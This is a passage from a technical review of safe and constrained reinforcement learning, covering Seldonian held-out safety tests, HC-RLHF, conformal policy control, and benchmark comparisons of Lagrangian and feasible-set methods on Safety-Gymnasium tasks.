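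Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far an ordinary Canary update can violate its constraints. Like CPO's bound, it does not account for estimation error, which here affects the variance as well as the mean and the advantages. The bound also grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, so it gives no finite value for the experiments, which used a factor of exactly 1.

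The omitted errors could be substantial. Each update on EcoAnt used 2,000 steps, which would be 20 episodes if each lasted 100 steps. At a violation probability of 2%, about two in three such batches would contain no violations. The estimate of B is also slightly too low on average, by σ²/(εN). With N = 20 episodes and ε = 2%, this bias is 2.5σ², or about 5% of the 49σ² that the variance contributes to B. The bias is small compared with Canary's built-in conservatism, but it makes policies look safer than they are.

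## Testing a candidate on held-out data before accepting it

Like most of the methods above, Canary evaluates a policy partly on the episodes used to train it, which can make the policy look safer than it is. An operator can avoid this without changing the training method by testing the finished policy on data not used in training and rejecting it if it fails.

### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ, where the user chooses δ. The usual design has four steps:

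1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Train one candidate on the training set, by any method.
3. Use the test set to compute a high-confidence bound on the candidate's true cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the cost limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

After "No Solution Found", the operator would normally keep the policy already in use.

The algorithm returns an infeasible candidate with probability at most δ. To prove this, let θ be the candidate, C(θ) its true cost, d the cost limit and U the upper bound on cost computed from the test data. For any fixed policy, U is at least the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ. This applies to θ because θ is fixed once training ends and the test data are independent of it. If the algorithm returns an infeasible candidate, then U ≤ d < C(θ), so the bound has failed. This has probability at most δ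 for every candidate that training could produce, and therefore also overall.

The proof makes no assumption about training, so the guarantee holds even if the barrier works badly. For example, if a careless implementation of IPO divides by a negative slack estimate and drives the true cost up to 60, the test will almost certainly reject the result. A better barrier makes the candidate more likely to pass.

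Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm often returned policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. It improved on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

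### A test with 1,000 episodes

In the running example, the standard deviation is 20, so a test with 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.63. At 95% confidence, the normal bound adds a margin of 1.645 × 0.63 = 1.04. The cost limit is 25, so a candidate passes if its average cost is at most 25 − 1.04 = 23.96.

| True cost of the candidate | Chance of passing, 1,000 episodes | Chance of passing, 4,329 episodes |
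|---|---|---|
| 23 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 24 | 47% | 95% |
| 24.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% |
| 26 | 0.06% | under 0.001% |

A candidate with a true cost of 24 is feasible but fails the test more than half the time. To pass 95% of the time with 1,000 episodes, a candidate needs a true cost of 22.9 or lower, which is two margins below the limit. The general-purpose algorithm of Thomas and colleagues accounts for this during training by testing a candidate only if it predicts, from the training data, that the candidate would pass with the margin doubled.

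The normal bound is more reliable with 1,000 episodes than with 50. In the earlier example of rare accidents, the infeasible policy passed in 61% of small batches, but now it passes about 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. An operator who wants a bound that holds for any distribution between 0 and 200 needs a margin of 3.4 with empirical Bernstein or 7.7 with Hoeffding's inequality.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an infeasible policy, but not the share of accepted policies that are infeasible. Suppose training produces a policy whose true cost is just above the limit of 25 in 90% of runs, and 23 in the rest. The infeasible candidates pass the test 5% of the time, so 4.5% of all runs return an infeasible policy. The feasible candidates pass 94% of the time, so another 9.4% of runs return a feasible one. About a third of the accepted policies are then infeasible,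 although the guarantee holds. If a training method's candidates nearly always fail the test, one that passes may well be infeasible.

### Repeated attempts on the same test set

Adjusting the training and testing again after each failure raises the chance of accepting a candidate that exceeds the cost limit, even with a fresh test set each time. If ten candidates each have a true cost just above 25, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With 20 candidates it is 64%. This is the same selection effect as before, but here it comes from the developer retrying until a candidate passes.

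Reusing a test set can make later candidates depend on the test data. In the extreme case, a developer looks up which test prompts produced harmful responses and trains on them. The next test result then provides very little information about how the model will respond to new prompts.

The damage from reusing the test set depends on how much the developer learns from each attempt. Suppose the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The third candidate is then designed only if the first two failed, so its design cannot depend on anything else about the test set. Three attempts therefore involve only three possible candidates, and by the union bound, testing each with error probability δ/3 keeps the total error probability at most δ. In the running example, this raises the margin from 1.04 to 1.35.

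If the test instead reports a score with 100 possible values, the developer could choose a different next candidate for each one. That gives one possible first candidate, 100 possible second candidates and 10,000 possible third candidates. Covering all 10,101 requires a margin of 2.8. A developer who can read individual test results has far more possible responses, so this correction soon becomes useless. It is safer to plan the number of attempts in advance, divide δ among them, and either reveal only the verdict or collect new test data for each attempt.

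*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a related idea for judges, which are models that check the safety of another model's responses. Its certificate holds for a class of judges at once, so a developer can choose the judge after seeing the data. However, the judge's description must include any configuration information needed to reconstruct it, so a choice made after seeing the data counts towards the judge's complexity.

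### HC-RLHF: the procedure for a language model

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues published in June 2025, applies the Seldonian procedure to Safe RLHF. It keeps the separate reward and cost models and the limit on expected cost, but adds a safety margin during training and a test afterwards.

The training constraint is

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

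where τ is the cost limit and

K = 4t₁/√B + 2t₂/√nₛ.

B is the number of samples in a training batch, nₛ is the number in the safety test, and t₁ and t₂ are the corresponding values from Student's t distribution. The multipliers 4 and 2 are empirical choices that account for comparing many candidates on the same data during training.

The experiments used δ = 0.1, 4,000 test samples and four processors that each handled 32 responses at a time. If B is the total of 128, K is about 0.5, so the training constraint requires the mean cost to be about half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that satisfies the training constraint should pass easily.

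A Lagrangian method with multiplier λ enforces the constraint. Because the constraint includes the standard deviation, each response receives a penalty of

λ[C + K(C − μ)²/(2S)],

apart from a constant, where C is the response's cost and μ and S are the mean and standard deviation. Chittepu and colleagues estimate μ and S from recent responses. The second term penalizes costs far from the mean in either direction. With K = 0.5, once a response is more than two standard deviations below the mean, making it even less harmful increases its penalty.

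After training, the candidate responds to the held-out prompts and the cost model scores its responses. The algorithm returns the candidate if the upper bound on the mean cost from a one-sided t-test is at or below τ. The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero without first subtracting τ from the scores. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but with τ = −9 it would pass a model with a mean cost of −5. An implementation should follow the paper's definition of the constraint, which subtracts τ.

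The t-test assumes that the average score is normally distributed, so Thomas and colleagues would call this version "quasi-Seldonian". The assumption is reasonable for 4,000 scores unless a few are extremely large. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments show

To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. With τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, it never returned a model whose mean cost exceeded the limit on a large separate data set.

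If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. The resampled training sets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Every candidate passed the safety test, so although the trials show that training produced models within the limit, they don't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

A second experiment varied the limit, τ, for a model with 3 billion parameters and a training set of 72,000 examples. HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit at all five values tested: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF did so at the first three but not at −9 or −12. There was only one trial per limit, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, so the results cannot establish either method's failure rate.

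They also compared the two methods' responses, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives HC-RLHF's wins and losses against Safe RLHF; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Criterion | Llama 3.2 3B: wins | Llama 3.2 3B: losses | Qwen2.5 3B: wins | Qwen2.5 3B: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, safety-related prompts | 28% | 17% | 35% | 20% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
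| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 29% | 49% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better on every criterion, but some of the leads are small for so few prompts. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. HC-RLHF trains under a much tighter limit, and the comparison does not include Safe RLHF with an equally tight limit. The tighter limit could explain the gain in harmlessness, but not by itself the gain in helpfulness, because tightening a limit cannot raise the best achievable reward. Some other difference in training, or chance, probably contributed.

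### What the guarantee leaves out

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to harm as scored by the cost model, which can differ from harm as judged by people. Dai and colleagues found that the cost models in Safe RLHF matched human labels on which of two responses was more harmful in 70% to 76% of cases, and on whether a response was safe in 85% to 96%. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time.

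These figures come from test sets of ordinary preference data. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that score well, so it may find ones the models misjudge. In the HC-RLHF experiments, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 92% of cases where both Qwen2.5 responses counted as safe. GPT-4o mini, on a different set of prompts, judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in only 57%.

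HC-RLHF also weakens the link between the cost limit and human judgment. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on labels that mark each response as safe or harmful, which makes zero the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues drop these labels and train only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining loss depends only on differences in cost, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of zero therefore need not mean "safe", which makes a certificate that the mean cost is below zero hard to interpret.

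An operator can avoid both problems by asking people to label the test responses. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, crowdworkers flagged 2.45% of responses as harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. If a new model had the same rate, a test with 1,000 labeled responses would typically give a 95% upper bound of about 3.4%, so the model would pass a limit of 5%. The labels would still contain human errors, but the guarantee would no longer depend on a learned score.

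The guarantee also assumes users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model's mean cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 10 on adversarial ones. If 5% of prompts are adversarial, the overall mean is −0.45. If users learn which adversarial prompts work and their share rises to 10%, the mean becomes 0.1, although the model has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues name adversarial adaptation as one way the guarantee can degrade.

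The procedure guards against deploying an unsafe candidate, but it does not make exploration safe, and the test itself can be unsafe. On a real machine, testing a candidate with a true cost of 60 per episode for 1,000 episodes would produce a total cost of about 60,000. The operator can stop the test early without weakening the guarantee, as long as stopping always means rejection. The operator can also test the candidate on reweighted episodes from the old policy if the two policies are similar enough to keep the weights small.

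### Later constraints for language models

Several later methods change the constraints a language model must satisfy during training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint to limit how often fine-tuning makes a model substantially worse on a safety prompt. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference, aiming for a policy that is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost.

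Other work enforces the constraint differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

The Seldonian proof doesn't depend on how the candidate was trained, so an operator can run the same test after any of these methods. To test the constraint in *Beyond Average Safety*, for example, the operator would score each held-out prompt 1 if the model had become substantially worse on it and 0 otherwise, then bound the average.

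### Conformal policy control

A Seldonian test can only accept or reject. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a way to make a risky policy usable by holding it closer to a safe one. The method needs a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss is at most a chosen tolerance α, and an optimized policy π that may have come from any training method. It samples from a mixture of the two,

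π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π(a|x), βπ₀(a|x)),

where x is the situation and a the action. The cap β limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the safe policy, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one that violates the constraint 30% of the time and one that never does. The safe policy picks the risky action 10% of the time, and the optimized policy picks it 80% of the time.

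| Cap β | Chance of the risky action | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 80% | 24% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the ideal cap is 1. The violation rates are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from earlier actions, reweighted to match each mixture. It starts with a small β and increases it until the estimated risk exceeds α, then keeps the last value that passed. It searches in this order because the risk may rise and fall as β grows.

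The estimate includes a correction that treats the next action, whose outcome is still unknown, as an observation with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Suppose 100 actions from the safe policy include ten risky ones, three of which caused violations. The algorithm then stops at a β of about 0.69, where the mixture picks the risky action 26% of the time and has a true violation rate of 7.7%, so the correction acts as a safety margin.

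To sample from the mixture, the algorithm can draw an action from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), repeating until it accepts one. At β = 1, it would accept 30% of draws in this example. Lowering the risk therefore takes more computation per action, but no retraining.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Prinster and colleagues limit the expected loss averaged over the random calibration data. This guarantee neither implies nor follows from that of a Seldonian algorithm, which limits the probability that the data lead to an unsafe policy.

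Suppose the tolerance is 10%, and half of all calibration sets lead to a policy with a violation rate of 5% while the other half lead to one with 15%. The average is 10%, so the conformal guarantee holds, but half of the calibration sets lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerance. A Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5% would rule this out, but it would allow 5% of calibration sets to lead to a policy that always violates the constraint and the rest to lead to one with a violation rate of 10%, for an average of 14.5%.

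The average guarantee suits an operator who calibrates many policies and cares about the total number of violations. The Seldonian guarantee is more useful to someone who will deploy one policy for years. An operator can also combine the two approaches by using the conformal method to produce a mixture and then testing that mixture on fresh data.

The conformal bound is also slightly weaker than a limit of α. The theorem states that the expected loss is at most

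α + max(α, B − α)ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration observation changes. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical algorithm approximates them. Like HC-RLHF, it assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same.

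The method also covers exploration, which is an important advantage. It can recalibrate β in each round of learning before the new policy acts, whereas a Seldonian test on fresh episodes has to run the candidate first. However, the operator must already have a safe policy and be able to compute how likely each policy is to take a given action.

### Experiments with conformal control

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which data points to learn from, with a limit of 20% on infeasible choices. The method met the limit on all three data sets and in some cases produced a more accurate model than training without the constraint.

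The second task was a synthetic version of biological sequence design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which broke the rules for a valid sequence. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Conformal control kept this share at the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations.

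In the third experiment, the method controlled a standard constrained Bayesian optimizer on a two-dimensional problem with a tolerance of 40%. The controlled optimizer stayed well below the tolerance at all three settings of its randomness, with similar or better reward, while the uncontrolled optimizer exceeded the tolerance at all three.

A separate experiment on medical questions used a related method that filters a model's claims instead of changing its policy. The method kept the share of false claims among the retained claims at or below each target, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

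The policy-control experiments are good evidence that the method can hold a violation rate near a chosen level, but the tolerances tested ranged from 20% to more than 60%. Such rates are acceptable when a violation only wastes an evaluation, but not when it injures someone. A tolerance of 1% would require at least 99 calibration observations, even if none contained a violation and all had equal weight. If the next action could have ten times the average weight, the same tolerance would require at least 990.

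## Comparing methods: what to measure and what the benchmarks show

A held-out test can certify a single policy, but it is not enough to judge a method, because each run goes through hundreds of policies and runs with different random seeds can differ greatly.

### Measuring a run

The experiments with CSPO and SB-TRPO collected 20,000 steps between updates, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. In the running example, with a cost limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 4.5. A policy with a true cost of 23 would appear to violate the limit in 33% of batches.

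A better method is to save policies at regular intervals and run each one on fresh episodes. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the standard error falls to 0.63. Testing all 500 policies from a run of 10 million steps would take 50 times as much data as the training did. Testing 20 of them takes only twice as much, which is usually practical in a simulator. The final policy always needs fresh episodes because training stops before that policy has collected any. A policy picked because its training batch looked good also needs them.

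These tests show how many seeds end with an infeasible policy, what share of the policies along the way exceed the limit, and by how much. The mean cost over seeds can hide all of this. Suppose an operator trains two methods with six seeds each:

| Method | True cost of the final policy, by seed | Mean cost | Seeds over the limit | Mean excess over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10, 12, 36, 38, 40 | 24 | 3 of 6 | 6.5 |
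| B | 23, 23.5, 24, 24, 24.5, 25 | 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

Both methods meet the limit on average, but half of A's seeds violate it by at least 11. Something similar probably happened in the C3PO experiments, where Milosevic and colleagues call a method admissible if its mean final cost is below 25. The standard Lagrangian version of PPO met this criterion on a simulated humanoid, with a cost of 12.7 ± 31.0 over five seeds. If 31.0 is a standard deviation, at least one seed exceeded the limit, because five values between 0 and 25 cannot have a standard deviation above about 14.

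Many papers, including *CSPO*, report an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the results. This is sensible for reward, where one lucky seed can distort an average, but for cost it can discard the worst failures. If five seeds have costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90, dropping the lowest and highest gives a mean of 22, while the ordinary mean is about 35.

Five seeds are also too few to show that failures are rare. If none of five violates the limit, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. Canary had four unsafe seeds out of 30 on two of its tasks, and a sample of five seeds would include none of them about half the time.

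Comparing rewards is fair only when the methods are equally safe, because a policy can often earn more reward by exceeding the safety limit. An operator can adjust each method's limit until their measured safety matches, then compare rewards. Wagner and colleagues came closest to this by varying SB-TRPO's safety setting and plotting reward against the share of safe episodes. The other methods mostly fell below the resulting curve.

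### Safety Gym and the early evidence against CPO

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 and used it to compare CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, the trust-region algorithm on which CPO builds. CPO, which came from an earlier paper led by Achiam, often violated the safety constraint, and the Lagrangian methods did better.

Xuan and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to errors from its linear and quadratic approximations and to inaccurate cost estimates, which shift the boundary of its estimated feasible set. In their own tests, with four to six seeds per task, CPO again exceeded its limit, although it earned the most reward on two of the five tasks. The Lagrangian methods were too cautious on one task and slow to meet the limit on another.

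Larger batches would reduce the errors in the cost estimates but not those from the approximations, so varying the batch size could help distinguish between the two explanations. Xuan and colleagues did not run this test.

### Benchmarks with a cost limit of 25

Most recent comparisons use Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. *CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table gives the cost and reward on seven tasks for a barrier method (IPO), two feasible-set methods (CPO and C-TRPO) and two Lagrangian methods. The figures are interquartile means over the last 100 epochs, where an epoch is one round of data collection and updating.

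| Task | IPO: cost / reward | CPO: cost / reward | C-TRPO: cost / reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost / reward | PID Lagrangian: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 / 3,124 | 19.6 / 3,056 | 18.0 / 3,043 | 24.3 / 3,134 | 25.3 / 3,190 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 / 6,270 | 18.3 / 6,213 | 15.9 / 5,451 | 25.5 / 6,415 | 26.4 / 6,417 |
| Hopper | 27.1 / 186 | 28.1 / 1,639 | 23.2 / 1,597 | 22.6 / 607 | 21.4 / 1,579 |
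| CarButton | 34.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.9 | 34.8 / 0.7 | 25.8 / 0.5 | 32.7 / −1.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 27.4 | 27.4 / 26.7 | 28.3 / 23.1 | 26.8 / 27.7 | 24.6 / 6.2 |
| PointButton | 28.6 / 7.9 | 25.0 / 7.0 | 28.9 / 6.5 | 24.1 / 9.1 | 24.0 / 1.4 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 / 23.4 | 26.9 / 22.6 | 24.8 / 19.3 | 22.0 / 21.8 | 25.1 / 6.4 |
| Average distance from the limit | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

IPO, tested in OmniSafe's version with a capped barrier weight, exceeded the limit on every task in the table. CPO and C-TRPO were well within the limit on Ant and Humanoid, two walking tasks, but far over it on CarButton, where a simulated car presses buttons among obstacles. The PID method stayed closer to the limit than CPO and C-TRPO on most tasks, but it earned very little reward on the four navigation tasks.

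CSPO was within the limit on all nine tasks, usually with the highest reward of any method that complied. On HalfCheetah, however, it earned 2,008, while the PID method earned 2,798 and C-TRPO earned 2,749, both also within the limit. The paper nevertheless describes CSPO's returns on the walking and running tasks as consistently the best.

Milosevic and colleagues used the same limit, number of seeds and number of steps, but measured cost at the end of training instead of averaging it over 100 epochs. Their tasks include five of the seven in the table above: Ant, Humanoid, Hopper, CarButton and PointGoal. The next table gives each method's average distance from the limit on those five tasks.

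| Method | Cost over the last 100 epochs, from *CSPO* | Cost at the end of training, from Milosevic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| CPO | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| C-TRPO | 5.6 | 8.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most accurate method by one measure and the least accurate by the other. Oscillation would produce this pattern, since a cost that swings around 25 can average close to 25 over 100 epochs while being far from it at any one moment. The two figures differ much less for the PID method, which damps such swings. Most of C-TRPO's distance from the limit was on the safe side.

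The implementations also differed, so oscillation is probably not the whole explanation. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 21.8 in one study and 9.4 in the other, while CPO, C-TRPO and the PID method each had similar rewards in both. PPO-Lagrangian's settings or code therefore mattered more than many of the differences between families of methods.

*CSPO* also counts the epochs in which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. The counts are out of 350 epochs if they cover the last 70% of training, where the paper measures violation frequency. Depending on the task, PPO-Lagrangian had 28 to 214 such epochs and the PID method had 108 to 148. The PID method recovered faster on seven of the nine tasks, but it also had more violating epochs on seven of the nine. Damping seems to make violations shorter without making them rarer. The counts include false alarms, and an excess of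 0.1 counts the same as an excess of 50.

### Benchmarks with a cost limit of zero

The methods compare differently when the limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues ran SB-TRPO and ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps each. They measured the share of the last 50 training episodes that had no violation, though those episodes span only two or three updates. The table averages that share over all seven tasks and gives the results for CarGoal as an example.

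| Method | Episodes without a violation | Tasks with positive reward | CarGoal: cost | CarGoal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 91% | 2 of 7 | 13 | −0.9 |
| C-TRPO | 92% | 2 of 7 | 8.5 | −2.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60% | 5 of 7 | 54 | 2.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 71% | 5 of 7 | 16 | 0.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 82% | 3 of 7 | 23 | −0.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 83% | 7 of 7 | 18 | 2.1 |

CPO had a lower mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, but usually with policies that barely did the task. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CPO on every task but violated the constraint far more often. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, though about a third of its episodes on CarGoal still had a violation.

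A cost limit of zero is particularly difficult for Lagrangian methods. Costs cannot be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that this makes the result very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. They also tested the other methods with a limit of 15, which made policies much less safe for little gain in reward on the easier tasks and raised reward modestly on the harder ones.

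Their combined measure, "safe reward", averages the returns after setting the return of any episode with a violation to zero. This works if returns are positive, but a violation improves the score when they are negative. On PointPush, for instance, CPO's mean reward was −1.6 but its safe reward was −1.2.

### Training cost and test cost

Off-policy methods can collect data with one policy and deploy another, so the two policies need separate measurements. Li and colleagues measured both for COX-Q, a Lagrangian method that restricts exploration when it predicts too much cost. They used ten seeds on four speed-limited walking and running tasks with a cost limit of 5, and on five navigation tasks with a limit of 10. On the speed tasks, COX-Q's test cost soon fell almost to zero, while its training cost stayed near or below the limit. In one of these tasks, none of the other methods could make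 the humanoid walk fast enough to break the speed limit, so the task did not test their safety.

Li and colleagues also trained five methods, all with Lagrange multipliers, in three simulated driving scenarios with a cost limit of 0.01. They tested each final policy for 2,000 episodes per scenario. The table gives totals across the three scenarios. "Unsafe events" are collisions and departures from the road, and a timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

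| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test episodes | Timeouts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

CAL was the safest method during training, while COX-Q produced the safest final policy. An operator training on real roads might therefore prefer CAL, and one training in a simulator would prefer COX-Q. ORAC had nearly as few test collisions as COX-Q, but it failed to finish in time in about one in six test episodes.

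There are enough test episodes to measure these particular policies well, but each method had only one training run per scenario, so the results give little indication of what another seed would produce. The PID method was also the only one that could not reuse old data, a serious disadvantage in a run of only 512,000 steps. The comparison shows how much Lagrangian methods can differ from one another, but it includes no barrier method and no version of CPO.

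### An independent benchmark

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests only existing algorithms, using industrial planning tasks such as scheduling power generators, managing inventories and blending raw materials. The main comparison covers eight algorithms on eight cases with a cost limit of 25.

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in five cases and CPO in four. This is a fairly controlled comparison of the two ways of handling a constraint, because both algorithms use a trust region and data from the current policy. In seven cases, no other algorithm had both a higher reward and a lower violation than TRPO-Lagrangian, while this was true for CPO in only one. Three Lagrangian methods that reuse old data met the limit in only one or two cases each.

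Ramanujam and colleagues also found that the cost in the last training epoch differed from the cost in testing by more than 100 in four cases for P3O and three for FOCOPS. These results contradict Li and colleagues, who treat training and test costs as identical for algorithms that, like these two, learn only from their current policy. The tests were limited, with only ten episodes per policy and no randomness in the environment in seven of the eight cases.

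### The case for Lagrangian methods

Besides being simple to implement, Lagrangian methods are less sensitive to a single bad batch than a barrier that divides by the estimated slack. After update k, the plain method changes its multiplier λ to

max(0, λ + α(Ĉₖ − d)),

where Ĉₖ is the batch average, d is the cost limit and α is the learning rate. The new multiplier is therefore at least λ + α(Ĉₖ − d). Adding this up over T updates gives

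average of (Ĉₖ − d) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(αT).

*CSPO* used a learning rate of 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian. At that rate, if the multiplier rises by 1 over 500 updates, the average batch cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.06. Sampling errors largely cancel over the run, and with 20 episodes per batch in the running example, they add an error of only about 0.2 to the average.

This explains why the method can be accurate on average, but the bound allows any amount of oscillation. The bound is also of little use if the multiplier keeps growing. The benchmark results fit this reading. Of the methods compared, PPO-Lagrangian was closest to the limit when cost was averaged over 100 epochs, and furthest from it when only the final cost was measured. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends additional safeguards for physical systems.

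### The case for feasible-set methods

Feasible-set methods restrict each update before it happens, so they should cause fewer violations during training. The safe gradient flow experiments give the clearest support for this: a much larger share of policies appeared safe with CPO than with either Lagrangian version. Those experiments used small navigation tasks with a cost limit of zero.

On the standard benchmarks, the advantage is less consistent. *SteinGate* (2026), whose method responds to the tail of the cost distribution, reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods. But CPO ran close to the limit or above it, and also violated it frequently. C-TRPO, which shrinks its steps near the limit, stayed reliably within it on the walking and running tasks but not on navigation tasks such as CarButton. The violation counts in *CSPO* would be a more direct test, but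 they don't include CPO, C-TRPO or IPO.

Milosevic and colleagues also argue that staying feasible from early in training leads to a higher final reward. They illustrate this with learning curves that they describe as hand-picked. In their full results, C3PO and C-TRPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods on PointGoal, although C3PO exceeded the limit there. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, both Lagrangian methods earned more than either C3PO or C-TRPO. Early feasibility may help on navigation tasks, but it does not seem to help in general.

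### What the comparisons leave untested

All of these results come from simulators, and the CSPO and SB-TRPO experiments used small policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. None of the tables includes LB-SGD, the barrier method with the strongest guarantee for every iterate, so IPO's poor results don't show how well barrier methods that adapt their step size to the slack would perform.

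Uneven tuning can also make comparisons unfair. *CSPO* uses one value of its main setting for the walking and running tasks and another for navigation, while each competing method keeps a single configuration throughout. Choosing the value automatically was about as safe but did not consistently achieve higher reward than the hand-picked values. Milosevic and colleagues gave C3PO the same settings on every task and used published settings for the other methods, which is fairer, though those may not suit every task.

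The largest gap in these comparisons is that none varies the batch size or adds errors to the recorded costs, so they cannot show which family works best with poor estimates. The missing experiment would be easy to run in a simulator. A total of 10,000 episodes allows 2,000 updates with batches of five episodes, 500 with batches of 20, 125 with batches of 80, or 31 with batches of 320. Running each method at all four batch sizes and testing the saved policies on fresh episodes would show whether more updates or more accurate updates give better results.
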